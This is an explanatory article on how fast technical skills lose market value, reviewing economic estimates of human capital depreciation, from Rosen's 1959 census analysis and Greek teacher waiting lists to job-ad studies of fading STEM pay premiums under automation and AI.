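# How fast technical skills lose value when work is automated

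## What it means for a skill to lose value

A technical skill earns money as long as its holder can still use it and someone will still pay for it. Either condition can weaken over time, and economists call the resulting loss depreciation, a term borrowed from accounting for machines and buildings. They usually state it as a rate, the share of a skill's earning value lost each year if the holder learns nothing new. Anyone deciding whether a long training is worthwhile has to guess this rate, which has become harder now that artificial intelligence (AI) does work that people trained for years to do.

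A software developer might earn 120,000 dollars a year, with 20,000 of that for knowing a particular framework, which is ready-made code on which companies build their applications. Another 50,000 might be for writing code that works, and the last 50,000 for judging whether a proposed design will break under heavy use or be impossible to change in two years' time. This split is invented, since nobody itemises pay this way, but it illustrates how differently the parts can change in value.

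A developer can lose the pay that comes from knowing a framework without forgetting anything, because employers can move to a rival framework. Pay for writing code can fall because the developer writes more slowly and makes more mistakes after three years in management, or because an AI system produces the same code for a few dollars, even if the developer is as quick as ever. Design judgement might keep its value in both cases and even become more valuable, but it also needs practice, and a developer who no longer reads and repairs real systems will probably get worse at it.

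All of this is human capital, meaning knowledge and skills treated as an asset that earns its holder income over time. Deming and Silliman (2025) review decades of research on it in *Skills and human capital in the labor market*. Across many countries and methods, a year of education raises earnings by roughly ten percent. They stress that this figure is not fixed, since it depends on how many people have the skills and how the technology of the day uses them. They also criticize economists for mostly treating human capital as a single quantity, measured in years of schooling or test scores. Applied to the developer, this approach would assign the same rate of loss to the framework, the coding and the judgement.

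### Price and quantity

The income from a skill is its price multiplied by its quantity. Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, wrote earnings as R × h, where h is a person's stock of knowledge and R is the rental price of one unit of it. It is a rental price because an employer can hire a person's knowledge but cannot buy it. When both R and h fall, income falls by slightly less than the sum of the two rates. If the price of coding skill falls 10% in a year and a developer's ability falls 4%, the developer's income from coding falls 13.6%.

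Migration shows that the price of a skill can change while the skill stays the same. Deming and Silliman describe research on people who moved to the United States. Their wages rose by an amount equal to 38% of the gap in output per worker between their home country and the United States, though presumably few of them became much more skilled during the move.

Disuse loss is a fall in the quantity of skill a person has because they have stopped practising. Observing it directly requires a measure of what people can do that does not depend on their pay. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) measures the skill of Greek teachers by their students' exam scores. New teachers joined a waiting list for posts in order of graduation date, and bureaucratic delays shifted those dates, so which of two similar teachers waited longer depended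 heavily on chance. Each additional year without formal work lowered the exam scores of a teacher's later students by about 0.05 standard deviations. Because the curriculum and teaching technology did not change, the study treats this decline as a loss of skill rather than obsolescence. Part of the gap, though, is experience that the waiting teachers never gained.

Ability also declines with age, but the decline varies with how much people use their skills. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) analyses literacy and numeracy tests that German adults took twice, 3.5 years apart. Among employed people who used these skills more than the median worker, average skills did not decline up to age 65, where the data end. Among those who used them less, decline began in the mid-thirties. Low skill may partly explain low use, since people who find arithmetic hard may avoid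 it, but the pattern is still evidence against assuming that everyone loses skill at the same fixed rate each year.

Skill obsolescence is a fall in what the market pays for an ability that the holder still has in full. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compared US wages in the occupations most and least exposed to AI from 2018 to June 2026. AI exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not how many jobs have been lost. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, each additional year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% more pay in the exposed occupations. Afterwards, that premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. The gain from an additional year of experience rose for workers about three years into their careers and fell for those about twenty-five years in. Most of these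 workers had finished their schooling long before, so the amount they had hardly changed while the pay associated with it fell.

Their explanation depends on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge exists in textbooks, manuals or code and can be taught formally, and AI now supplies much of it at little cost. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down, like a developer's sense that a design will not hold up. If the two work best together, tacit knowledge becomes more valuable as codified knowledge becomes easier to get, while experience with superseded tools and routines loses value. The wage data are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because years of schooling and years since school are crude measures of the two kinds of knowledge. Also, if employers hired fewer beginners after 2022 and kept the best, part of the early-career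 gain comes from the change in who was in the sample.

The older literature uses these words differently, which causes confusion. Rosen uses "obsolescence" for losses that come with calendar time and "depreciation" for losses that come with a person's age. *How Susceptible are Skills to Obsolescence?* (Walter and Lee, 2022) divides depreciation into a technical or internal kind, from ageing and lack of use, and an economic or external kind, from a lower market value. It credits the first attempt to separate the two in earnings data to *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles* (Neuman and Weiss, 1995). Walter and Lee's division closely matches the one between the quantity of a skill and its price. It is more useful than Rosen's because the two kinds of loss have different remedies, since practice restores a lost quantity but not the price of a framework that nobody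 wants.

The two losses can also reinforce each other. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who work alongside AI and step in when it fails. In the model, a single variable determines both how often the human skill is needed and how often the worker practices it. As the AI becomes more reliable, demand for the skill falls and workers have fewer chances to maintain it. A developer who corrects AI-written code only once a month faces lower pay for that skill and will probably also get worse at it.

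### Losing a job is something else

A layoff can immediately cut a person's earnings even when their skills and what the wider market pays for them haven't changed. If a developer's employer closes, a new employer won't pay for knowledge of the old company's code, its customers' habits or which colleague understood the billing system. The developer may also need years to find a job that fits as well.

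In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Loss*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) studied workers in Washington state who lost established jobs through no fault of their own during the Great Recession. These workers' hourly pay dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered slowly. The loss of valuable matches between particular workers and employers explains more than half of the drop.

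De Grip and van Loo (2002), in *The Economics of Skills Obsolescence*, note that much of the literature counts it as obsolescence when skills specific to one company lose their value because that company closes or restructures. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, also lists firm-specific obsolescence due to restructuring. This is defensible, since knowing one company's systems is a kind of skill and has no market value elsewhere. But grouping these losses with those caused by technology would make every bankruptcy count as evidence that technology is making skills obsolete, and many companies fail for other reasons.

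These losses often happen together. Suppose a firm closes because its product is out of date. Its engineers lose jobs that matched their skills, and other employers now pay less for their speciality. If they then spend a year out of work, they lose some ability too. The fall in laid-off workers' earnings combines all three losses, so it does not directly measure how fast skills depreciate.

### Half-life and present value

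Suppose a skill loses value at a constant yearly rate d, with the loss running continuously. A skill that earns 1 today then earns e^(−dt) after t years. Setting that equal to one half gives the half-life, the time in which the skill loses half its earning value:

half-life = ln 2 / d ≈ 0.69 / d

A skill that loses 4% of its value a year will lose half of it in about 17 years, a large part of a career. At 15% a year, that takes less than 5 years. Some published estimates are lower than 4% and others are higher than 15%, partly because researchers measure different things.

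The second formula gives the worth today of all the income a skill will bring. Each future year's income shrinks twice, by e^(−dt) because the skill depreciates and by e^(−rt) because money later is worth less than money now, where r is the discount rate. Adding up over a working life of T years, for a skill that starts by earning one unit a year, gives:

present value = (1 − e^(−(r+d)T)) / (r + d)

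With r at 5% and T at 30 years, a skill that never depreciates is worth about 15.5 times its starting yearly income. That falls to about 10.4 times at a depreciation rate of 4%, and to 4.0 times at 20%. A course that costs 60,000 dollars in fees and lost earnings and adds 10,000 dollars to yearly pay at first is therefore a good investment at 4% but not at 20%.

Depreciation acts exactly like a higher interest rate, because r and d affect a skill's value only through their sum. Faster depreciation also makes the length of a career matter less. Economists since the 1960s have argued that people should learn early because they then have decades to collect the returns. At 4% depreciation, cutting the remaining career from 30 years to 10 removes more than a third of the skill's value. At 20%, the same cut removes about 8%, because most of the income would have come in the first decade anyway.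 When skills depreciate quickly, the length of their remaining careers gives little reason to train a 25-year-old rather than a 50-year-old.

A constant rate is a simplification, because frameworks tend to fall out of use abruptly, when a few large companies drop them. The present-value formula still works for such cases if d is the yearly chance that the skill becomes worthless. A steady 20% yearly decline and a constant 20% yearly risk of losing all value give the same expected value, although they feel different to the person with the skill.

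A single rate also misleads when a job combines skills that lose value at different rates. If the developer's framework knowledge loses 20% a year, coding 10% and design judgement 2% (again, invented figures), their combined value, weighted by pay, starts out falling by about 8.3% a year. Ten years at that rate would leave $52,000 of the $120,000. Calculating each skill separately leaves $62,000, because by then the faster-fading skills have lost most of their value and what remains is largely judgement. The average rate by that point is closer to 5%.

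### Gross and net rates

Both formulas require the gross rate, which is the loss before any new learning, but people's pay reflects the net change after learning. Two developers could both have flat pay for a decade even if one's skills lose 15% of their value each year and the other's lose 3%, as long as each learns enough to replace the loss. If both then stopped learning for two years, the first would have about 72% of their earning power left and the second 94%.

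Rosen ran into this problem at the outset. Comparing the pay of people a year apart in age doesn't isolate a year's decay, because people also learn at work. Pay rises for at least 15 years after graduation at every level of schooling, whereas decay alone would make it fall from the first job onward. Next year's stock of knowledge is this year's stock, minus depreciation, plus whatever the person learns in between, and nobody observes that last term. A researcher with 40 years of earnings data has 40 observations and more than 40 unknowns, because learning can differ from year to year and the depreciation rate is also unknown.

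To separate depreciation from new learning, Rosen had to make an assumption about how people learn. He assumed that they stop some years before retirement, when too little time remains to recover the cost, so that late-career pay falls at the gross rate of depreciation, with no new learning to offset it. The assumption is reasonable, but a general rise in the price of skill can mask the fall in pay, and failing health can exaggerate it. Dinerstein and colleagues separated the two differently, using the Greek waiting lists, where teachers with equal experience had waited for different lengths of time. For inexperienced teachers, they estimated depreciation at 4.3% a year and the gain from a year of experience at 6.8%.

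Flat pay also hides what workers give up to learn. In Rosen's model, jobs that teach more pay less, because workers in effect buy the learning out of their wages. A developer who spends every Friday learning new tools to stay level is using a fifth of the working week to offset depreciation.

This matters for any field that trains people for years before they are fully useful. One example is AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm and where many entrants spend years on programming, mathematics and machine learning. Over a five-year training, a skill loses about 18% of its price if the price falls 4% a year, and 63% if it falls 20% a year. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a trap that makes this worse, in which AI makes a skill easier to teach while lowering the wage it earns, so schools can end up steering students towards it. In a research field,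 a skill's usefulness also depends on more than its price. Code may become nearly free, but someone will still have to know whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to test.

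## How yearly depreciation rates are measured and what they are

Published estimates of how fast skills lose value range from under 0.5% to 17% a year, and in some industries and decades skills gained value instead. Researchers can't observe the rate directly, so they infer it from people's pay or, occasionally, from tests of what people can do. With every method, they risk mistaking something else for a loss of skill.

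### Inferring the rate from pay over a career

Rosen wanted separate rates for obsolescence and ageing, but he could not estimate them from a single year of data. Among people with the same schooling, anyone who is a year older also left school a year earlier. He therefore estimated one combined rate, using the average 1959 earnings of white American men at each age from a one-in-a-thousand sample of the census.

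Rosen's method relies on late-career pay, after people have stopped learning, but his sample was too small, with fewer than 20 college graduates at each age past 60. He had to use earlier years, when people are both gaining and losing knowledge. Fast learning with fast loss produces the same earnings curve as slow learning with slow loss, so he could only estimate a minimum depreciation rate, the rate that would apply if existing knowledge did not help people learn more. This minimum was about 10% a year for college graduates and 15% for high-school graduates. These rates imply half-lives of at most 6.6 and 4.3 years, which Rosen called "implausibly small".

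The floors are also imprecise. Rosen fitted the curve by trying values 0.05 apart, so a floor could be 10% or 15% but not 12%. For high-school graduates, a curve with a 10% floor fit almost as well as the one he chose, explaining 94.4% of the variation in average earnings rather than 94.6%.

### When schooling pays less with each year

Many later estimates use a wage equation that Neuman and Weiss introduced in *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles*. Ordinary wage equations add up the effects of schooling and experience. Theirs also includes the product of the two, so that the return to schooling can change over a career. Walter and Lee write it like this:

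ln w = β₀ + β₁E + β₂(E × x) + β₃x + β₄x² + controls + error

Here w is the hourly wage, E is the level of education and x is years since the person left education. β₁ is the pay premium for education at the start of a career. The key coefficient is β₂, the change in that premium with each further year. If β₂ is negative, schooling is worth less the longer ago it took place.

Using German survey data on full-time workers from 1984 to 2017, Walter and Lee estimate β₁ at 0.602 and β₂ at −0.012 for university graduates. Because the equation is in logarithms, these estimates mean that a new graduate earns about 83% more than someone with the same experience and only basic secondary schooling. The premium falls to about 44% after 20 years and about 27% after 30.

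The reported depreciation rate of 1.2% a year is a share of the graduate's whole wage, but only the part of the wage that comes from the degree is losing value. That part shrinks by about 2.7% in the first year and halves in about 21 years. Putting 1.2% into the half-life formula gives 58 years, which is too long. The 21-year figure is approximate because the model compares people only with their own earlier selves, so the degree's starting wage premium depends on those who changed education level during the survey. Other rates from this equation probably need a similar correction, which would bring them somewhat closer to the higher estimates.

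Interpreting β₂ as obsolescence also assumes that ageing affects everyone's pay equally, whatever their schooling. Neuman and Weiss found some evidence for their interpretation in the 1983 Israeli census. The effect was stronger in high-tech industries, where knowledge should go out of date faster, and there is no obvious reason why ageing alone would produce that pattern. Later results fit this pattern less well. Ramirez (2002), in *Age and schooling vintage effects on earnings profiles in Switzerland*, found greater depreciation for better educated workers in both low-tech and high-tech manufacturing. Lentini and Gimenez (2019), in *Depreciation of human capital*, estimated rates of 1% to 6% a year across 15 sectors in OECD countries between 1980 and 2005. The losses were mainly in sectors that employ many skilled workers, regardless of how technology-intensive those sectors were.

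Lentini and Gimenez also found that skills gained value in low-skill sectors in the 1980s and in high-skill sectors in the 1990s. β₂ can turn positive because it depends on what employers will pay, and their demand for an old skill sometimes grows. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to technology. If universities produce many more graduates, employers may pay less for a degree even though what the graduates learned is still current.

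Depreciation also varies with the type of education. In Walter and Lee's results, workers with vocational training lost 1.1% a year and those with higher vocational training 1.4%, while people with a general high-school diploma gained about 0.9%. When occupations were grouped by their main kind of task, the rate for university graduates was lowest in analytical work, such as research and design (0.9%), and highest in interactive work, such as managing (2.0%). Walter and Lee had expected analytical work to be among the kinds that depreciate fastest. The result is mildly encouraging for people in technical jobs, but the gap between the two rates is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. The data also end five years before ChatGPT's release.

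Murillo's *Human capital obsolescence* (2011) applied the same equation to Spanish surveys from 1995 and 2002. Between the two surveys, the estimated yearly loss in value fell from 0.7% to 0.4% for schooling and from 3.8% to 1.8% for experience. Skills are unlikely to have become twice as durable in seven years, and the fall may reflect the fact that the surveys covered different people. Murillo says the study's main weakness is the lack of data that follow the same workers over time.

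Some studies use "depreciation" differently, to mean a fall in what the market pays for experience. Pimienta Gallardo, Huber Bernal and Ocegueda Hernández (2026) found in *Depreciación del Capital Humano en México* that a year of experience added 3% to Mexican workers' pay in 2005 and only 1.6% in 2024. This result cannot be used in the half-life formula because it does not give the yearly loss on experience a worker already has.

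### Models that include later learning

The highest rates come from *Empirical estimates of the rate of depreciation of education* (Groot, 1998), which found that education loses 11% to 17% of its value a year in Great Britain and the Netherlands. At 11%, less than a tenth of the original value is left after 20 years, and at 17% about a fortieth. Yet the German graduates still had a premium of about 44% at that point. These results can both hold only if graduates keep learning more than other workers and so replace most of what they lose. This is possible, since Rosen found that college graduates learned more efficiently at any given rate of depreciation.

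Arrazola and de Hevia (2004), in *More on the estimation of the human capital depreciation rate*, proposed an alternative to Groot's model. Their model accounts for what people learn after school and for the earnings they give up while learning at work. In models of this type, what people learned at school shrinks to (1 − δ)ᵗ of its original amount after t years, where δ is the depreciation rate, and later learning adds to what is left. Because (1 − δ) is raised to a power, an ordinary linear regression cannot estimate δ, so researchers call these models non-linear.

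For Spanish men and women, the result was 1% to 1.5% a year, about a tenth of Groot's figure. Groot left out later learning, but this should have made his rates too low, because learning normally hides depreciation. The two studies also covered different countries, and nobody seems to have run both models on the same data. The non-linear models have a weakness too, because they must assume how much people learn at each age, which wage surveys do not record.

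*A proposal to estimate human capital depreciation*, a Spanish study using 1994 data on male employees, estimated a rate of about 1% a year. The rate was the same at every level of education but varied with recent unemployment and with whether the worker had taken training courses. Murillo's rates, from the same country a year later, rose with schooling. Weber (2014), in *Human capital depreciation and education level*, applied the Arrazola and de Hevia model to Swiss workers between 1998 and 2008. Vocational education lost 0.9% to 1.0% of its value a year and academic education 0.6% to 0.7%. A faster loss for vocational education makes sense, since vocational courses teach particular techniques that employers can abandon, but the difference is small.

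### People who stop working

Career breaks make skill loss easier to see, because people who have left work are not learning on the job. Mincer and Ofek (1982), in *Interrupted Work Careers*, followed married women in a long-running American survey. The women's real wages were lower when they returned than when they had left, and the drop was larger after longer breaks. Their wages then grew relatively fast. This may be because restoring rusty skills is quicker than learning new ones, or because the women needed some time to find a suitable job. Either way, the lasting loss is smaller than the first wage after a break suggests.

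The wage of someone returning from a career break can also be low when their skills are intact. An employer may distrust a gap in a CV, or the returner may accept a poor job to get started. The work may have changed during the break, which would be obsolescence. People with weaker prospects also tend to take longer breaks, so part of the wage difference between people who take long and short breaks probably existed before the breaks began.

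Testing people's skills directly avoids the problems with using wages to measure skill loss. *Time out of work and skill depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2008) used two rounds of a Swedish literacy survey, from 1994 and 1998, that tested how well people could read and use printed information. But most people's pay depends on much more than literacy, and a test of general skills can miss the loss of skills specific to an occupation.

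### The Greek waiting lists

The study of Greek teachers by Dinerstein and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties, because it measures results in the classroom and much of each teacher's wait was due to chance. The study compared only teachers of the same subject who had graduated in the same month. It also used their original rank on the waiting list instead of their actual wait, because some teachers, such as parents of three or more children, could move up the list.

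The drop in scores of about 0.05 standard deviations for each year of waiting comes from 22 high schools where the researchers could match teachers to their students. National data on 608 small school districts gave a drop of 0.068 per class. A teacher who is one standard deviation better than average raises scores by 0.23 standard deviations, so a year of waiting lowered scores by almost a quarter of that amount. A year of waiting also reduced students' chances of university admission by 1.8 percentage points, from 67%. One online summary of the study gives the drop in scores as 0.09, but the 2022 revision of the paper and the published article both give 0.05.

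In the district data, a year of waiting still lowered students' scores by 0.044 standard deviations among teachers with equal experience. The study models a teacher's effect on scores as the logarithm of teaching skill, so the depreciation rate is 1 − e^(−0.044), or 4.3% a year. A year of teaching adds 6.8%, so after depreciation a new teacher who works ends the year 2.5% more skilled, while one who waits ends it 4.3% less skilled.

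This is disuse loss rather than obsolescence, because the curriculum and teaching technology did not change and exam scores do not depend on what anyone pays for teaching. The disuse was only partial. In a survey of 200 current and former teachers, just over half had given private lessons while waiting, and 39% had worked outside education, for instance as waiters. The rate also includes any effect of being a year older and of lower motivation after a long wait.

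The 4.3% estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8%. The estimate for the more experienced teachers in the 22 schools was 17.2%, but its standard error of 22.5 points leaves almost any rate plausible. Measuring teaching skill on a logarithmic scale is also an assumption, and a different scale would give a different percentage. A 4.3% loss measured in exam results also may not mean a 4.3% loss in market pay.

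Unlike the wages in Mincer and Ofek's study, the teachers' results did not recover quickly. The gap was at least as large in the end-of-year exams as in the first semester. However, these teachers had little reason to regain their skills quickly, since neither their pay nor their next posting depended on how well their students did.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table gives the main estimates as their authors reported them, without the correction for the size of the education premium.

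| Study | Country and years | Group | Yearly loss | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen | United States, 1959 | White men, college / high school | At least 10% / 15% | Obsolescence and ageing combined |
| Groot | Great Britain and the Netherlands, published 1998 | Education in general | 11–17% | Combined |
| Arrazola and de Hevia | Spain, published 2004 | Men and women | 1–1.5% | Combined |
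| *A proposal to estimate human capital depreciation* | Spain, 1994 | Male employees | About 1% | Combined |
| Weber | Switzerland, 1998–2008 | Vocational / academic education | 0.9–1.0% / 0.6–0.7% | Combined |
| Murillo | Spain, 1995 and 2002 | Schooling | 0.7%, then 0.4% | Mainly obsolescence |
| Lentini and Gimenez | OECD countries, 1980–2005 | 15 sectors | 1–6%, with gains in some decades | Mainly obsolescence |
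| Walter and Lee | Germany, 1984–2017 | University graduates | 1.2% | Mainly obsolescence |
| Walter and Lee | Germany, 1984–2017 | General high-school graduates | Gain of 0.9% | Mainly obsolescence |
| Dinerstein and colleagues | Greece, 2004–2011 | New teachers | 4.3% | Disuse |

Several of these studies compare people of different ages in the same year. Rosen's 60-year-olds had left school decades before his 25-year-olds, and if schools improved in between, the older men would have earned less without losing any skill. *Golden Ages*, which compares the American and Chinese labour markets, separates the effects of experience from those of birth cohort and calendar year. In the United States, experience accounts for almost all of the earnings pattern, so comparing ages within one year gives a fair picture of a career. In China, cohort and calendar year both had large effects over thirty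 years, so the same comparison would be badly wrong. Rosen's American data are therefore probably safe from this problem, and his own check found no sign that later high-school graduates started out with more knowledge.

Rosen's choice of whom to count as a worker is harder to defend. He included people who were out of work or retired and recorded their earnings as zero, so illness and retirement look like lost skill and push the rate up. Walter and Lee studied only full-time workers, so their later data omit engineers who left the workforce after their speciality collapsed. This makes skills look more durable than they were.

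Learning also lowers the German rate. Graduates may well take more courses and get more demanding work than people with less schooling, and β₂ measures only the loss that remains after this additional learning. The 1.2% is therefore closer to a net rate, whereas Rosen and Groot were trying to measure a gross one. Learning cannot fully explain the lower rate, because Arrazola and de Hevia allowed for it and still found only 1% to 1.5%.

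### Do skills have a half-life of five years?

A popular claim is that skills have a half-life of five years or less. The idea that knowledge has a half-life is at least half a century old. Pimienta Gallardo and colleagues credit work on the half-life of professional knowledge to Dubin in 1972, and in 1975 Rosen mentioned studies that used citations to calculate half-lives for scientific publications. Those half-lives measure how long researchers keep citing a publication, which is a poor guide to the pay of someone who learned its contents. Even a good estimate from 1972 could not show how fast skills lose value now. The link between this early work and the modern five-year figure is unclear.

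A skill that halves in value in five years loses about 13% of its value each year. Of the estimates in the table, only the upper part of Groot's range and Rosen's lower bound for high-school graduates are that high. Rosen did not believe his own figure, and Groot's is about ten times a later model's estimate for Spain. However, Dinerstein and colleagues list depreciation rates of 15% and 21% in models of the whole economy, and an estimate of 31% for white-collar workers who change industries. Such figures depend heavily on the rest of the model, and the same list includes an estimate of 6% to 8%.

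There is very little evidence that skills in general have a five-year half-life. The better-identified Greek estimate implies a half-life of about 16 years, even for people who are barely practising. A particular programming framework could easily lose half its value in five years, but these studies measure whole educations and careers, so they can't confirm that or rule it out.

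## Why pay advantages fade faster in technical careers

Job advertisements list the skills employers want, so they show more directly than pay or test scores which skills employers have stopped wanting. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used them to explain why graduates in computer science and engineering start out earning far more than other graduates but then seem to lose part of that lead. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) They argue that technical jobs change faster than others, so more of a technical graduate's knowledge goes out of date each year. Their evidence on changing jobs has held up well, but the fade in pay is in doubt because a later study that followed the same people over time found almost no fade.

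### Skill change in job advertisements

Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company, collected ads from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites and coded the skills in each one. Deming and Noray compared 22.7 million ads from 2007 and 2019. The average ad listed nine skills, out of about 15,000 in the data. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become 20 times as common. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had either vanished by 2019 or become a fifth as common.

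In 2019, 47% of ads for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with 29% of all ads and less than 20% of ads in education and law. These figures compare ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so they don't just reflect changes in which companies advertise online. About 16% of the 2007 computing ads asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash. Employers therefore added skills much more often than they dropped them, and a new requirement does not make a worker's existing skills worthless.

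Experienced technical workers face the new requirements too. Employers asked for a new skill in about 41% of ads for computing and engineering jobs, whether the job was entry-level or required 12 years of experience. In other occupations, the share was 29% for entry-level jobs and 24% for jobs requiring four or more years of experience.

Deming and Noray also gave each occupation a score for its total amount of change:

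skill change = sum over all skills of |share of ads in 2019 − share of ads in 2007|

One measure of skill change adds up how much the share of an occupation's job ads asking for each skill rose or fell. If Python went from 5% of the ads to 25%, it would add 0.20 to the score, and so would a language that fell from 25% to 5%. Computing occupations scored 4.80 and engineers 3.77, compared with an average of 3.01. School teachers scored 1.64 and drivers 1.27. The *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (Deming, 2020) gives scores for narrower occupations, including 6.29 for web developers and 5.00 for application developers.

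The score rises when employers add or drop a skill, and it does not measure pay, so a score of 4.80 does not mean that computing skills lose 4.8% of their value a year. It also probably understates change in licensed professions, because a hospital doesn't need to list a new technique that every medical school now teaches.

### The race between learning and obsolescence

Deming and Noray's model treats pay as the result of a race between what people learn at work and what goes out of date:

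pay in year t = w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

In the model, first-year pay is w × H, where H is the knowledge a worker brings from school and w is the pay for each unit of usable knowledge. Each year after that, the worker learns a fixed amount, a, but loses a fixed percentage of their total knowledge as new tasks replace a share, Δ, of the job's tasks. In a fast-changing job, much of each year's learning only makes up for this loss, so pay flattens early. The model does not explain why such jobs pay well at the start. Deming and Noray attribute the high starting pay to applied degrees, which teach skills that employers want at the time.

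A simple example shows how quickly a pay advantage could disappear. Suppose learning adds 5% a year to workers' pay in two fields, while obsolescence takes away 4% a year in the fast-changing field and 1% in the slow one. Pay then grows by 1% a year in the fast field and 4% in the slow one. If the fast field starts 30% ahead, its lead is gone after ln 1.3 / 0.03 ≈ 8.7 years, and after 20 years the slow field pays 40% more. The shared 5% doesn't affect these results, but if learning added 8% a year in the fast field, its lead would not shrink.

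The model also predicts that able workers, who learn quickly, are more likely to leave fast-changing jobs as they get older. Suppose a unit of knowledge earns the same in two careers, and a graduate has 10 units that are useful in the fast-changing career and 8.5 that are useful in the slow one. By the next period, the worker has learned more, but 20% of all knowledge useful in the fast-changing career and 10% in the slow one has become obsolete. A slow learner who adds 2 units stays, because staying earns 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 and moving earns 10.5 × 0.9 = 9.45. A fast learner who adds 5 units would earn 15 × 0.8 = 12 by staying and 13.5 × 0.9 = 12.15 by moving. Moving pays more for the fast learner because they have more knowledge to lose, and the 1.5-unit head start from school in the fast-changing career is a smaller part of their total.

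This example assumes that everything people learn at work is equally useful in the new career. Deming and Noray say their predictions also hold if only part of it carries over. They also conclude that the most able workers will always switch, but the formula behind this conclusion leaves out the difference in w between the two careers. When that difference is included, even the fastest learner will stay if the fast-changing career pays enough.

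### How much the advantage fades

To test the model, Deming and Noray used data for 2009 to 2017 from the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey. Computer science and engineering majors earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and 33% more at age 50. Business majors' advantage fell from about 38% to 20%. Science and social science majors started with earnings closer to those of the other graduates, and their earnings rose relative to theirs with age. Most other majors never quite caught up with the technical ones.

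An earlier version of the research, Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), reported a much steeper fall, with the return to applied technical degrees dropping by more than 50% in the first decade of working life. The simple averages support this, since the pay gap between these graduates and those without a STEM degree shrank from 44% at age 24 to 14% at 35. After controls for differences such as race and years of education, the premium was 39% at 23–24, 26% at 30 and 17.5% at 40, a fall of a third by 30 and more than half by 40.

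The 50% claim about degrees no longer appears in the published article. There, the premium falls from 45% to 33%, a drop of only about a quarter, over some 25 years. The working paper covered only men born in the United States, whereas the article includes women and immigrants and uses a different comparison group. In the article, the premium does halve within ten years for people who work in computing and engineering but studied something else, falling from about 40% to 20%. The advantage grew with age for computer science and engineering majors who worked in other fields, which suggests that the fade has more to do with the jobs than with the degrees.

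How much the pay advantage fades also depends on whether the data include education majors. Deming and Noray compared majors whose typical jobs changed at different speeds, with a gap about as large as that between computer science and history. The faster-changing major paid 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at 50. Without education majors, who are only 9% of the sample, the premium fell from 52% at 24 to 16% at 50. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because fixed salary scales determine most teachers' pay, but the result is still very sensitive to one small group.

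Many technical graduates leave technical work. Among computer science and engineering majors, 59% had computing or engineering jobs at age 26, and 41% did at age 50. Moves into management jobs outside technical fields account for almost all of the difference.

Surveys that followed young Americans and tested their aptitude give some support to the prediction about able workers. At age 23, graduates who scored one standard deviation above average were 4.9 percentage points more likely to work in STEM than average graduates. By 34, the difference was 1.6 points. Deming and Noray also report that, by 34, able STEM majors had lost their entire pay advantage over equally able graduates in other subjects. Their calculation appears to omit a coefficient from their table for how STEM majors' pay changes with age. Including it leaves able STEM majors about 8% ahead, but the estimates are too imprecise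 to rely much on either result.

### Promotion, selection and cohorts

People leave technical jobs for many reasons besides obsolescence, such as promotion. In the working paper, the share of applied technical majors in management rose from 6.5% in their early twenties to 27.5% at 50. Among graduates without a STEM degree, it rose from 10% to 26%. Becoming a manager is normal for graduates, so most of the move out of engineering may have little to do with skills going out of date.

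Promotion could also make the pay advantage seem to fade within technical jobs. If companies promote their best engineers into management, average pay among the remaining engineers will fall behind even if nobody's skills have lost value. But this can't explain the fade among all technical majors, because that comparison includes the people who became managers. The working paper also measured the difference in skills between senior and junior ads for the same occupation, as a rough check on differences in career ladders. Controlling for this difference did not change the main results.

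Early figures may also overstate the pay advantage of technical majors, because many of the strongest graduates in other subjects are still studying or working part-time in their twenties. Deming and Noray tested this by filling in the missing earnings with assumptions that favoured the other subjects. The pay advantage for computer science and engineering still faded, though slightly less. The result for business majors was less reliable. Controlling for aptitude scores barely changed the return to a technical degree.

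Deming and Noray also used newspaper job ads to study earlier decades. The rate of skill change in STEM jobs more than doubled around 1980, as computers spread, and fell again in the 1990s. In the mid-1970s, STEM workers aged 23 to 26 had almost no additional pay premium relative to older ones. That premium rose to 24% in the mid-1980s and fell to 8% in the late 1990s. This timing fits the model, but it would also fit a hiring boom, in which companies compete for new graduates and are slower to raise the pay of existing staff. The premium was high again around 2000, during the technology boom.

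Whatever the reason, these figures show that technical graduates from different decades started with very different pay advantages. This is a problem for the main result because the American Community Survey, like Rosen's census sample, observed each person only once. If the older engineers never had as large a lead as the young ones, the data will show a fade that nobody experienced.

Choi, Kinsler and colleagues checked this in *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2025) by linking people from the same survey to their earnings records. The records cover 27 states from 1985 to 2019, with about 18 years of earnings for each of 2.4 million people. The table shows how the pay of computer science and engineering majors changed between ages 23–24 and 49–50, relative to a group of mostly humanities, education and health majors.

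| How the study compared pay | Change in technical majors' relative pay |
|---|---|
| One year of earnings for each person | −15% |
| All available years for the same people | −3% |
| The same, removing permanent differences between people | +7% |
| The same, also allowing for postgraduate degrees and time worked | +2% |

The pay advantage barely fades when the same people are tracked through their careers. Even the −15% in the first row corresponds to a gap in pay growth of only about 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with 3 points in the simple example above. With a 0.6-point gap, a 30% advantage would last about 40 years. The Census Bureau's 2026 version of the study, *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, again reports that technical majors' pay grows at least as fast as other majors' pay.

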